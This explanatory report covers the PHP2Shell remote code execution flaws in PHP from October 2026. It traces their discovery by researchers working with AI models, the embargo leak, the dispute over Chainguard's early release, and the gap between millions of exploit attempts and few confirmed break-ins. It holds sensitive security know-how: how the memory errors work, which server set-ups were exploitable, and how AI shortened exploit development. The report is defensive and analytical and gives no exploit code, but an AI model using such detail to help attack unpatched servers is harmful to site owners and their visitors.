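# Attacks on the PHP2Shell flaws in October 2026 and the compromise of Palo Alto Networks firewalls

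## The two PHP flaws and how they were found and fixed

PHP2Shell is the common name for CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, two security flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Researchers working with AI models found them in August 2026, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October. Attackers were probing servers that same week, a few of them before the fixes came out. The most serious break-ins confirmed over the following days were on Palo Alto Networks firewalls, not websites.

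### PHP and what a flaw in it exposes

PHP runs on the server, the computer that stores a website. When someone requests a page, a PHP program gathers the content, often from a database, assembles the page and sends it to the visitor's browser. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used programs for building and editing websites, run on PHP, as does MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia uses.

The owner of such a site therefore depends on two layers of code. The top layer is the site's own software, such as WordPress and its plug-ins, and the PHP engine underneath runs it. A flaw in the top layer affects only the sites that use the flawed program. For example, Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes two flaws from July 2026 that are easily confused with PHP2Shell because of their name. They are in WordPress itself, only in versions released since December 2025, and do not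 affect Drupal sites.

The PHP2Shell flaws are in PHP itself, beneath WordPress and the site's own code, so updating WordPress doesn't fix them. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, stress that the flaws threaten a site even when its own code is secure. Whoever runs the server has to replace PHP, and for small sites that is usually a hosting company the owner has never spoken to.

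The Wiz researchers also write that PHP powers 70% of all websites, a figure that press accounts have repeated, but they give no source beside it. It most likely comes from W3Techs, a survey firm that inspects a large sample of websites and publishes the share using each server-side language, counting only sites whose language it can identify. The figure measures how common PHP is. It doesn't show which version a site runs or whether an attack on it would work, and it counts an abandoned blog the same as a busy shop. It is a reasonable ceiling for the share of websites exposed on the morning of 21 October, because almost every PHP version then in use had at least one of the flaws. The full title of the Wiz post overstates the figure as "70% of the Internet". The figure also leaves out devices that are not websites, including the Palo Alto Networks firewalls.

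Both flaws allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine over the network, in this case without a password or account. According to the security firm Malwarebytes, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), the commands run with the permissions of the PHP process, which can be enough to steal a site's data, change its pages or install a hidden way back in. This is often a web shell, a small program left on the server that lets the intruder return and run more commands. Updating PHP afterwards fixes the flaws but does not remove the web shell.

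The PHP process normally runs with limited permissions. An intruder generally needs a second flaw or a careless configuration to gain root access, which is full control of the machine.

### The flaws and their severity

Both flaws are memory errors that PHP leaves behind when it handles a fatal error, an error so serious that PHP abandons the page it was preparing. In CVE-2026-109618, incomplete internal data can survive the interruption, and PHP may later treat it as valid. In CVE-2026-109619, PHP can keep a reference to memory it has already freed, and a later request may then use that memory as if it were still valid.

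The count of two flaws depends partly on how the bugs were numbered. Tzadik and colleagues describe four exploitable bugs under the two register numbers and mention further variants of the same pattern elsewhere in PHP's code.

Both flaws score 9.2 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, where 9.0 and above is critical, according to Rijo (2026) in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*. A score of 10.0 had circulated the day before, when word of the flaws leaked. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, rejects most of the leaked details but agrees that the alarm about severity was warranted.

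By 21 October, researchers had proved more about the attacks on some PHP set-ups than on others. PHP can run inside the Apache web server, as a module, or beside the web server as a separate service, usually PHP-FPM. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) reports full code execution through the first flaw on the Apache module with default settings, before any of the website's own code runs. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, also reports code execution on PHP-FPM, but only through the website's own software. Daubois, writing the same day, knew of no complete exploit for PHP-FPM. The two statements are consistent if Daubois meant an attack that works whatever software the site runs. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who depends on the site's own software has to know something about each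 target.

For the second flaw, the Foundation confirmed the memory error and a crash, and the reporter demonstrated code execution against one real application on the Apache module. In its own tests, the Wiz team used the first flaw to run commands without logging in on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, and used the second to do the same on Drupal and WordPress.

Tzadik and colleagues also found that an attacker could read parts of the server's memory without running commands there. That memory may hold passwords, access tokens and keys that belong to other visitors or to the server. Such a theft would leave no web shell for an investigator to find.

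### How Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found them

The first report came from an audit by the security firm Calif, which OpenAI had invited to join Patch the Planet, a programme that connects security researchers with open-source maintainers. Calif picked PHP as a target and started on 30 July 2026. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* dates the discovery to 1 August.

Calif's researchers had not expected to find anything critical because they assumed that every lab had already checked PHP with AI. Earlier in the year, the PHP Foundation had in fact helped arrange a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. It credits its success to the questions it asked, which built on a remotely exploitable memory flaw that researcher Stefan Esser disclosed in 2004. Both the model and the knowledge of that earlier flaw contributed,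 but nobody has published a comparison showing how much each did.

The first bug gave Calif a way to execute code on WordPress. The team looked for better variants and found two more that led to reliable attacks. A Calif researcher reported the problem to PHP on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same root cause the same day. The PHP Foundation calls OpenAI's report independent, but the overlap is less surprising given that Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and with its model.

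Wiz submitted its report on 24 August, and OpenAI reported further ways to attack the same weakness on 18 September. OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both flaws independently, whereas the PHP Foundation describes Wiz's report as additional ways to exploit a cause that was already known. Either way, separate teams with access to frontier models found the same weakness within a few weeks of each other. Others could have found it too, which is one reason to take seriously the attacks that defenders recorded before the patch.

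Tzadik and colleagues argue that the underlying errors had been in PHP for more than a decade, and that the difficulty of turning them into a working attack had protected websites. An attacker had to chain several flaws, adapt the result to the way each target arranged its memory, and test it extensively. With frontier models, the team could build and adapt exploits for several applications in hours. Wiz sells security products and benefits if the threat looks large. But the history of the first flaw supports the argument, because PHP's developers had seen the error two years earlier and could find no way to attack it.

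### The signs in 2024

In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it, the nonprofit OSTIF organised it and the French firm Quarkslab carried it out. Calif credits the auditors with rediscovering the memory problem. The PHP Foundation says more specifically that one of PHP's core developers noticed the first signs while fixing another issue Quarkslab had reported. The Foundation's account is more reliable, because it had that developer under paid contract and is closer to the events. Calif also points to an even earlier sign of the problem, a 2020 bug report that looked harmless and drew little attention.

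In 2024, the developers knew about an error and had a theory of how an attack might work. Nobody found a concrete way to carry it out, and other problems with a clear impact took precedence. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) says the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them.

According to the Foundation, PHP's security team drew up several competing repairs, but each had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, and some would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline. Others required the developers of many third-party extensions to change their code, which the team thought impossible to coordinate. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and it feared the consequences of releasing the wrong repair. Few people knew the engine well enough to help, and they had other duties. Work stopped and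 restarted for months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action. That is unfair to the team, which released no repair in those months but did work on one.

The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the security team made decisions and its lack of resources. The claim about resources deserves some caution, since the same post appealed to companies for support. However, a week before the release, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) had already described a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Admitting that the team could not reach a decision also does not help the Foundation raise funds. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions. In early November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two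 years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on a post-mortem that made the same central point, that a small team of maintainers had known of the issue well before the public did.

### Why the repair took ten weeks

The release came 71 days after Calif's report. That is within the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software maker before publishing, but it is a long time for a flaw this severe.

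The main reason was that the errors were in memory management and error handling, parts of PHP that nearly every request uses. A careless repair could have slowed down or broken a great many websites at once. The trade-offs of 2024 also still applied. But the team now knew that a working attack existed, and from 11 August the repair became the first priority for everyone on the Foundation's security staff, who ended up working through weekends and around the clock. The patch also had to block the new attack routes that arrived on 24 August and 18 September, as well as Calif's original one.

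Meanwhile the security team continued its ordinary work, which AI had increased. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 register entries for other flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

The rest of the time went into preparation outside PHP. OpenAI says it led a two-month coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers, and it credits PHP's maintainers with the fixes and the release. Companies including Cloudflare, Akamai, Fastly, Google and Microsoft used the time to prepare guidance and protections for customers who could not update at once. Some of these protections were web application firewalls, which sit in front of a website and block requests that resemble known attacks. Such a filter gives customers more time to update, but Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*,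 reports the PHP team's warning that only the update gives complete protection.

The partners had agreed to publish on Thursday 22 October. After the leak on the 20th, PHP brought the release forward and published the fixes at 13:30 UTC on the 21st.

### Fixed and affected versions

PHP's developers maintain several branches of the language and released a fixed version of each. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists these versions as 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12. A server running an earlier release from any of these four branches was still vulnerable.

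Reports describe older PHP versions differently, mostly because they cover different questions, but their statements are compatible. Daubois lists everything below 8.2.35 as affected, along with the earlier releases of the three newer branches, and sets no lower limit. Tzadik and colleagues say that nearly every version back to 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of the flaws. The safe assumption is that any web server running PHP 8.1 or older is affected, although an old version may have only one of the two flaws and nobody has published a working attack for every old version.

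The PHP project issued no patches for those older versions on 21 October. The threat-tracking site OffSeq mentions patches for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 without naming who made them. They probably came from operating-system vendors and hosting companies, some of which maintain old versions for their own customers. Vulnerable servers are therefore hard to count from outside, because a version number such as PHP 7.4 doesn't show whether a server has a vendor's patch.

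Servers that installed the October versions still needed later updates to be fully protected, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that the patch fixed the problem at its core and removed all variants. Two days after the October release, PHP disclosed a related flaw that requires an unusual configuration, and postponed the fix to the next regular release. On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws that allow remote code execution. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of these repairs completed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. PHP (2026) announced version 8.5.13, the release for the newest of the four branches, the same day.

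### Attempts, successful exploitation and mass exploitation

Accounts of the attacks often use "exploitation" for events of very different severity. A request that looks like a PHP2Shell attack, sent to a website running an unpatched version of PHP, counts as an exploit attempt whether or not it works. The server may ignore the request, or a process on it may crash, which suggests that the flaw is present but not that the sender got in. A filter or log can record that the request arrived, but usually can't establish what happened next.

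Confirming successful exploitation requires evidence that the stranger's commands ran on the bakery's server, such as a web shell that appeared just after the request or a connection from the server to a machine the stranger controls. Mass exploitation would mean that the same program, without adjustment, also ran commands on the servers of thousands of other shops with different hosts, PHP versions and settings. By the Wiz team's description, PHP2Shell was poorly suited to this because the researchers had to adapt their attack to each target. AI shortened that work to hours per application, which is a serious risk for a chosen victim but still far from a single program that works against every site.

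Early news reports are easy to misread without these distinctions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports initial attempts on 17 October and mass activity shortly after the patches. The article uses "exploitation" to include attempts and "mass" to describe their number. When Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted", he was referring to successful break-ins on a large scale. The two reports can both be right, and neither establishes how many servers attackers had entered by then.

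## The leak and the attacks seen before the patch

By mid-October, close to 100 companies and projects were preparing for the PHP release under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing about the flaws until the fixes were out. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes that number from Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member. Information about the flaws leaked on 20 October, about a day before the patch. Amazon's decoy machines had already recorded the earliest known attack attempt on 17 October.

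### The last days of the embargo

PHP reserved register numbers for the two flaws on the evening of 12 October, according to the timeline in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). GreyNoise is a security firm that records scans and attacks with sensors across the internet.

Over the following days word reached more companies, including Chainguard, which supplies other firms with ready-built software packages called images. Barnes summarises a timeline later given by its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard searched PHP with its own tools and a leading AI model, which it asked in simple terms to look for serious flaws, and found the same issue. On Saturday it received the full details, confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report and helped test the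 fixes.

Lorenc wrote this while defending a disputed decision, and the account of the search is Chainguard's own. But it is believable, because Calif, which had no such hint, says it made its discovery two days after its audit began. If Lorenc is right, news that PHP had a serious flaw was enough for a company with a good model to find it overnight.

### How the details got out

At around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the two register numbers began circulating on forums and social media. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces them to a Hacker News post that has since disappeared. The post announced two PHP flaws of maximum severity, said that they affected versions as far back as PHP 5, and gave 22 October as the disclosure date. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed that a disclosure under those numbers was coming.

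The forum user later said the leak was an accident and that they had not known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. If so, the information had probably already passed through someone who left out the terms of the embargo. It may also have started to spread earlier. Lorenc dates the first leaks to Monday and Tuesday, and Greig, writing on Wednesday, puts the first rumours two days earlier, on Monday. Greig may have misread the PHP Foundation, which dates the trouble to Tuesday, two days before the planned release.

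PHP responded with an advance notice announcing fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It also corrected the severity score from 10.0 to 9.2 and reserved the right to release the fixes earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to patch. The forum user's date of 22 October was correct when posted, though Poireault treats it as a mistake. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day because of the leak, as Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure*.

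No technical details had leaked until about 20:00 UTC, when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation says the video revealed more about the flaws and sped up other people's work on attacks.

During the evening people posted attacks they said worked, and one claim was that someone had rebuilt an attack with AI and put it online. The Foundation looked into several of the posted attacks and found none that worked. Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the repair team, also checked some of the screenshots on social media. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that several of these attacks worked only against a specially modified test set-up and did nothing against the standard one.

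These checks covered only some of what was circulating, and anyone who planned to use a working exploit had reason to keep it private. Rebuilding one with AI was possible, since Lorenc says Chainguard built an exploit with little effort. The claim that someone publicly posted a working exploit before the patch remains unsupported.

### The morning of 21 October

Chainguard published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, hours before anyone else. Attackers could then compare the fixed software with the old version to look for changes. GreyNoise's sensors first recorded related activity at 08:36 UTC, 55 minutes after the images were published. The images may not have prompted this activity, because the numbers, the video and claims of attacks had been circulating since the day before.

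PHP released its fixes at 13:30 UTC. The public register entries for the first and second flaws followed at 13:48 and 13:54. The Hacker News (the news site, not the forum of the same name) puts publication at around 14:00, the scheduled time. The Foundation complained that Chainguard was "more than six hours" early, counting to the scheduled time, but Chainguard was slightly under six hours ahead of the actual release.

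### Who recorded attacks before the patch

Amazon runs MadPot, a network of honeypots, which are decoy machines put online to record attacks. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports MadPot's findings from a company blog post by CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security. The first attempt arrived on 17 October from an address tied to a commercial anonymisation network, a service that hides where traffic comes from. Moses wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained information about the exploit before disclosure. Amazon evidently believed that the sender knew something about the flaw and had not just sent a request that happened to resemble an attack.

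More probes reached Amazon's decoys in the hours before the release. Their content and infrastructure differed enough that Amazon suspects more than one actor. Amazon does not know whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. The headline of Riley's article, that attacks began four days before the patches, is accurate if "attacks" means attempts.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) gives a later start. OffSeq's decoys received their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patch and two hours after Calif's video appeared. Four addresses sent requests of that kind. Five others sent a different kind, starting at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, after the patch was released. Nine addresses in two days is a small number, and one person can use several. The decoys could not be exploited, so OffSeq could record attempts but not break-ins.

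OffSeq's observations begin on 20 October and GreyNoise's on the 21st, so neither can confirm or contradict what Amazon saw on the 17th. Cloudflare's count of thousands of attempts before the announcement covers only the last ten hours. The case for an attack during the embargo therefore depends on Amazon alone. Amazon's report is credible because the company observes from a very large network and was open about what it didn't know, but it is still one company's interpretation of what its own decoys recorded.

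### Where the first attempt could have come from

The public leaks cannot explain the attempt of 17 October, because the forum post and Calif's video came three days later and Chainguard's images four days later. The sender had found the flaw independently, had got information from someone involved in the repair, or was a researcher or partner running a test.

Attackers could have found the flaw themselves. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same weakness within weeks, and criminals and state agencies can use AI too. The timing is some evidence against this. The errors were many years old, but the first recorded attempt came in the last five days of the embargo, just as more companies were hearing about the flaws. An attacker who had found the flaw independently would have had no particular reason to start then. But this is a single observation, and an attacker who had the flaw earlier may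 have avoided Amazon's decoys or used it only against chosen victims.

A leak from the repair effort fits the date better. Distributors had the patch in advance, nearly 100 vendors were involved, and Lorenc's account shows that at least one hint had passed informally between companies the day before. An insider could have leaked details without bad faith. The hint that prompted Chainguard to look could have prompted someone else too, in which case a leak and an independent search would both be part of the explanation. Nobody has publicly identified a partner who passed details to an attacker.

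Testing also fits the date, because Chainguard was helping to test the fixes that same Saturday and makers of web application firewalls were preparing rules to block the attack. Testers normally work on their own machines, but a researcher trying to find out how many servers were exposed might send requests across the internet and reach a decoy. The use of an anonymisation network is weak evidence either way, since both researchers and criminals use such services. Moses calls the sender an attacker, which suggests that Amazon did not recognise the traffic as a partner's. The testing explanation would be easier to judge if the partners disclosed which tests they had run and from which addresses.

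The evidence doesn't rule out any of the three explanations for 17 October. The leak is enough to explain the attempts from the evening of 20 October onwards, because by then anyone could know that PHP had two critical flaws, and many people had seen the video. Researchers may still have made some of those attempts. The variety that Amazon saw makes it unlikely that a single tester sent all the early traffic.

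### Whether AI found the flaws before attackers did

OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this. Calif found its first bug on 1 August, 77 days before the attempt Amazon recorded, and there is no published evidence of an earlier attempt.

That is weaker support than it looks, because honeypots are good at catching people who scan the internet widely. A spy agency with a working PHP attack would more likely use it rarely, against particular targets, and the version of the attack that only reads a server's memory leaves little evidence. Amazon advises companies to make their own investigations reach back at least to 17 October, when its evidence begins, but a search that started on that date would miss any earlier intrusion.

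A human developer had already seen the first flaw's memory error in 2024, so "found" here means that the work with AI showed attackers could use it. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's statement is true of that discovery, and OpenAI qualified it correctly. OpenAI also has an interest in the claim, since its model and programme produced the finding.

### The dispute over the disclosure

Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the cooperation between researchers and AI companies was in some ways a model but broke down "at the moment of truth". Most criticism since then has been about Chainguard.

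Lorenc gives three reasons for releasing early: Chainguard had easily found the flaw and built an exploit, much was already public, and there was evidence of active exploitation. He says other security companies under the embargo had confirmed by Tuesday night that attackers were using exploits, and that coordinated disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that case. Chainguard made its fixed builds available to everyone, not only its customers. Lorenc also apologised to PHP's maintainers for the added stress.

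Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that no successful exploit was known even at the time of release. He says Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc notified the other vendors but not PHP, but neither man has said exactly who was told what, or when.

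Amazon's findings, which came out after the release, partly support both men. Someone had been trying to attack before the patch, as Lorenc believed, but nobody had shown that an attempt worked, as Adermann maintained. In its notice, PHP listed "evidence of active exploitation" as a reason to release early, without specifying whether failed attempts counted. Barnes argues that they cannot count, because someone is always probing and no embargo would survive if they did. His argument is less convincing for a flaw that is supposed to be secret, since a stranger who probes for it has learned something about it. But by Tuesday night the leak had made probing likely, so probing was weak evidence that anyone had a working attack.

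Barnes's stronger objection is that Chainguard's decision helped only the people who could switch to its fixed images that morning. Everyone else had to wait almost six hours while attackers could study the repair. Dusch made the same point to Barnes and added that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster.

The leak also raised the question of why PHP didn't publish the fix at once on Tuesday. The Foundation says distributors were still packaging it, so an immediate release would have left many users without an easy way to install it. According to Dusch's explanation, relayed by Barnes, this takes time because the PHP project publishes source code, while most servers get PHP from suppliers such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat or from ready-made images, each of which has to build its own version. Some suppliers also needed fixes for PHP versions that the project no longer maintains.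 Firewall makers needed early notice so that their filters would be ready on release day.

This is a good reason to tell many parties in advance, but each additional party made a leak more likely. In its statement, the Foundation blames the forum leak, Calif's video and Chainguard's release. Its promised reforms, as Greig describes them, concern its own organisation. One aim is to alert the Foundation's leadership much sooner when the repair of a serious flaw stalls. That addresses the delay since 2024, but it would not have stopped a forum user who had never heard of the embargo.

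## Millions of attempts: what was counted and what officials said

Attack traffic grew sharply after PHP published its fixes on 21 October. The best-known figures, which count exploit attempts, come from Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites. A day after the release, officials in several countries still knew of no successful attempt.

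### Cloudflare's figures

Prince gave the numbers in a post on X less than a day after the release. AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes them in full. Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total had reached millions by the time Prince posted.

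The reported counts are only orders of magnitude. "Thousands" in 10 hours means fewer than 1,000 an hour, and "tens of thousands" in 45 minutes means at least 13,000 an hour, so the rate rose at least thirteenfold as soon as the flaws were public. The likelier cause is the announcement, from which attackers, researchers and site owners all learned at the same moment what to test for. A better exploit could hardly have spread that quickly.

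The attacks may have begun before the series does, because a filter can recognise an attack only after someone has written a rule for it. Cloudflare (2026) had switched on rules for PHP2Shell before the public disclosure, and Prince didn't explain why the series begins 10 hours before the announcement. CrowdSec (2026), a security firm whose users share data on attacks, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild: 1,187 IPs, No Mass Exploitation Yet* that its own rule went live at 10:13 UTC on 21 October and blocked its first request 24 minutes later. Earlier requests could have reached the same servers without being counted.

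AsiaOne also attributes the millions of attempts to Amazon and gives no separate number. It adds that Amazon saw widespread exploitation but mentions no evidence that attackers' commands ran on anyone's machine, so "widespread exploitation" is best read as describing attempts.

### How a filter arrives at millions

When a request matches a web application firewall's rule for PHP2Shell, the firewall counts it as an attempt and usually blocks it. The total is therefore a count of requests, and a poor guide to the number of attackers or victims. A program that sends one request to each of a million websites produces a million attempts. Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of sites, so a single thorough scan of its customers would be enough to produce a figure as large as the one Prince gave.

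Researchers also scan the internet and owners test their own sites, so not every sender means harm. GreyNoise leaves out sources it regards as benign and lists reconnaissance separately from exploit attempts, but Prince did not mention any such sorting in his post. Some matches may also be mistakes. Fastly, another company that filters web traffic, published advice on telling PHP2Shell traffic from two look-alike campaigns running at the same time, and a loosely written rule would have counted all three.

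Many people who did mean harm were using tools that could not work. CrowdSec cites findings from two other security firms. Sansec found in tests that the publicly circulating exploit code failed against a default PHP installation. VulnCheck counted hundreds of supposed exploits on a code-sharing site, very few of them legitimate. Running one of these fakes against a long list of websites added to the total number of attempts but probably endangered nobody.

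A request that the filter blocks never reaches the website, so most of the attempts Cloudflare counted probably could not have succeeded, whatever version of PHP the site was running. To detect the attempts that did succeed, a filter must also examine the server's response. On the day of the PHP release, Cloudflare (2026) announced a general feature that does this and explained that inspecting requests alone can miss successful exploits. Its PHP2Shell rules also used both requests and responses. Cloudflare was therefore better placed than most to notice a break-in, yet Prince reported only attempts. This is weak evidence that the company had found few successes or none, because an attacker's commands can run without leaving any trace in the page that the server sends back.

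### A worked example from Delft

The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab records attacks with honeypots and a network telescope, a block of unused internet addresses that receives only unsolicited traffic. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security firm Suzu Labs, relayed the lab's figures in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By the morning of 26 October, the lab had recorded more than 50,000 PHP2Shell requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries.

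That is about 80 requests per address, but some addresses may have sent far more than others. If ten had sent 4,000 requests each, the other 590 would have sent about 17 each. The Delft totals are consistent with both this and an even spread. Senders elsewhere did differ widely. One address sent 269 requests to the decoys run by OffSeq, while half the addresses in CrowdSec's data sent only one.

Fewer than 600 attackers may have used the 600 addresses, since one person can rent or hijack hundreds of machines. The sending machines were in 70 countries, but their operators may live elsewhere.

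The busiest hour came on the morning of 26 October, with more than 5,100 requests, about a tenth of the 50,000 total. That was nearly twelve times the average since the patch of about 440 an hour. One person starting one program can cause a burst like that, but the timing shows that interest had not faded after five days.

Of the roughly 600 addresses, 171 had moved beyond probing to sending code to run on the target, or droppers, small programs that install further malware. This is the most informative of the Delft numbers, because someone who only wants to know whether a server is vulnerable has little reason to send it malware. Calderone concluded that someone probably had an exploit they believed worked, though that belief may often have been wrong, given the number of fakes in circulation. Calderone described the Delft data as a measure of noise and the volume of scanning.

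### What other networks recorded

GreyNoise counted 209,276 exploit attempts from 414 addresses between 21 October and the evening of 28 October. It confirmed that two succeeded, both on its own decoys. CrowdSec counted 10,073 blocked requests from 1,187 addresses between 21 and 25 October. Its data come from 1,730 filters that 771 organisations run.

| Network | Period in October | Attempts | Sending addresses | Average per address |
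|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Up to the night of the 21st | Millions | Not given | Not known |
| CrowdSec | 21st to 25th | 10,073 | 1,187 | About 8 |
| Delft lab, as relayed by SC Media UK | Up to the morning of the 26th | More than 50,000 | More than 600 | About 80 |
| GreyNoise | 21st to 28th | 209,276 | 414 | About 505 |

GreyNoise recorded about twenty times as many attempts as CrowdSec, from roughly a third as many addresses. GreyNoise's longer counting period explains part of the gap. The rest is probably due to the difference between decoys and filters, since an attacker can keep trying against a decoy but has less reason to continue once a filter blocks the first request. The totals can't be meaningfully added together, because the same scanner may appear in all of them.

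CrowdSec reported smaller figures but learned more about the senders, because it could check what each address had done before. On Thursday 22 October, 405 new addresses appeared within five hours. Of these, 72% had attacked React2Shell, an earlier flaw in the web software React, during the previous 90 days. CrowdSec concludes that one existing fleet of machines had switched to a new target. The number of new addresses then fell from 612 on Thursday to about 130 a day and stayed there through the weekend. By contrast, the number of addresses attacking React2Shell had grown 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

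Most senders also gave up quickly. In five days, 82% of the addresses sent three requests or fewer, and only 24 sent ten or more to the same filter. Since the known attacks on PHP2Shell take several requests to one server, CrowdSec interprets the traffic as testing. The blocking must have cut some attacks short, so the senders would have been more persistent against an unprotected site than the data show. But the number of new addresses doesn't depend on blocking in the same way, and the fact that it stayed flat is good evidence that no reliable attack had spread among criminals by 25 October. The burst that Delft recorded the next morning is consistent with this, because it was a rise in requests, which a few senders can produce.

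### Suspected North Korean scanning

The threat-intelligence firm CYFIRMA reported a campaign that would add very little to any of these totals. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), the operators used 21 hijacked machines to probe 216 selected hosts that were unpatched or only partly protected. The hosts belonged to governments, banks, airports, logistics firms, manufacturers and online payment platforms in the United States, the EU, the Gulf and much of Asia. The operators deliberately kept the scanning slow and low in volume.

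CYFIRMA attributes the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a Korean-speaking operator affiliated with the Lazarus Group, the usual name for hackers who work for North Korea. CYFIRMA says the operators coordinated through a closed channel on an anonymity network, and that it had earlier seen people using two of the channel's account names run covert operations for the same hackers.

This is weak evidence for attribution to a state. A Korean speaker is not necessarily in North Korea, and account names can change hands or be used as a disguise. The earlier sightings are stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check them because they come from CYFIRMA's own monitoring of a closed channel. The firm sells this kind of intelligence and has a commercial interest in a dramatic finding, although its rating of "moderate confidence" is suitably restrained.

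The description of the scanning is useful even if the attribution is wrong. Someone who has already picked out 216 vulnerable machines at valuable organisations can realistically adapt an attack to each one, as exploiting PHP2Shell required. However, CYFIRMA described probing and reported no break-in by this group.

### What officials knew on 22 October

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, contrasted Prince's figure of millions of attempts with statements from officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, who had seen no attempt succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, said the agency had observed attacks but no successful use of the flaws. Matthijs van Amelsfort, head of the Dutch cybersecurity agency, had no indication that anyone was actively misusing them. Valtori, which runs IT services for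 the Finnish state, gave a similar answer about its own systems.

Caspers also said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". While preparing for the release, the BSI had expected attackers to move much faster. His remark is credible because the BSI was urging people to patch and had no reason to play down the danger. It also matches what the Wiz researchers had said about having to adapt their attack to each target.

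*Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations on 21 October to patch immediately, but said it had not yet observed exploitation. The security firm watchTowr said the same day that it was seeing active attempts to exploit both flaws. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) noted that watchTowr had not established how many organisations, if any, attackers had compromised.

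CISA and watchTowr may have been looking at different traffic, or they may have meant different things by "exploitation". On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the list of flaws that US federal agencies must patch by a deadline. When Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, asked what the agency had seen, a spokesperson pointed to a rule under which "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. The listing therefore doesn't prove that anyone had broken into a real server, and CISA declined to discuss victims.

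The officials' statements on the 22nd were also early. National agencies learn of most break-ins from victims, who may take weeks to notice one, if they notice at all. The agencies' silence about break-ins is therefore poor evidence against a few careful intrusions, but much better evidence against mass exploitation. If even one in a thousand of several million attempts had worked, thousands of websites would have run attackers' commands within a day, and some of the damage would have been hard to miss.

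People close to the repair also reported no widespread break-ins. Elizabeth Barron, executive director of the PHP Foundation, said on the 21st that it had seen no working exploits. Barron presumably meant exploits by attackers, since Calif and Wiz had both demonstrated working exploits of their own. Ryan Austin, a Calif researcher, said exploitation did not appear to have taken off. But Matt Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. A capable attacker could presumably do the same in secret.

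### Official warnings and precautionary shutdowns

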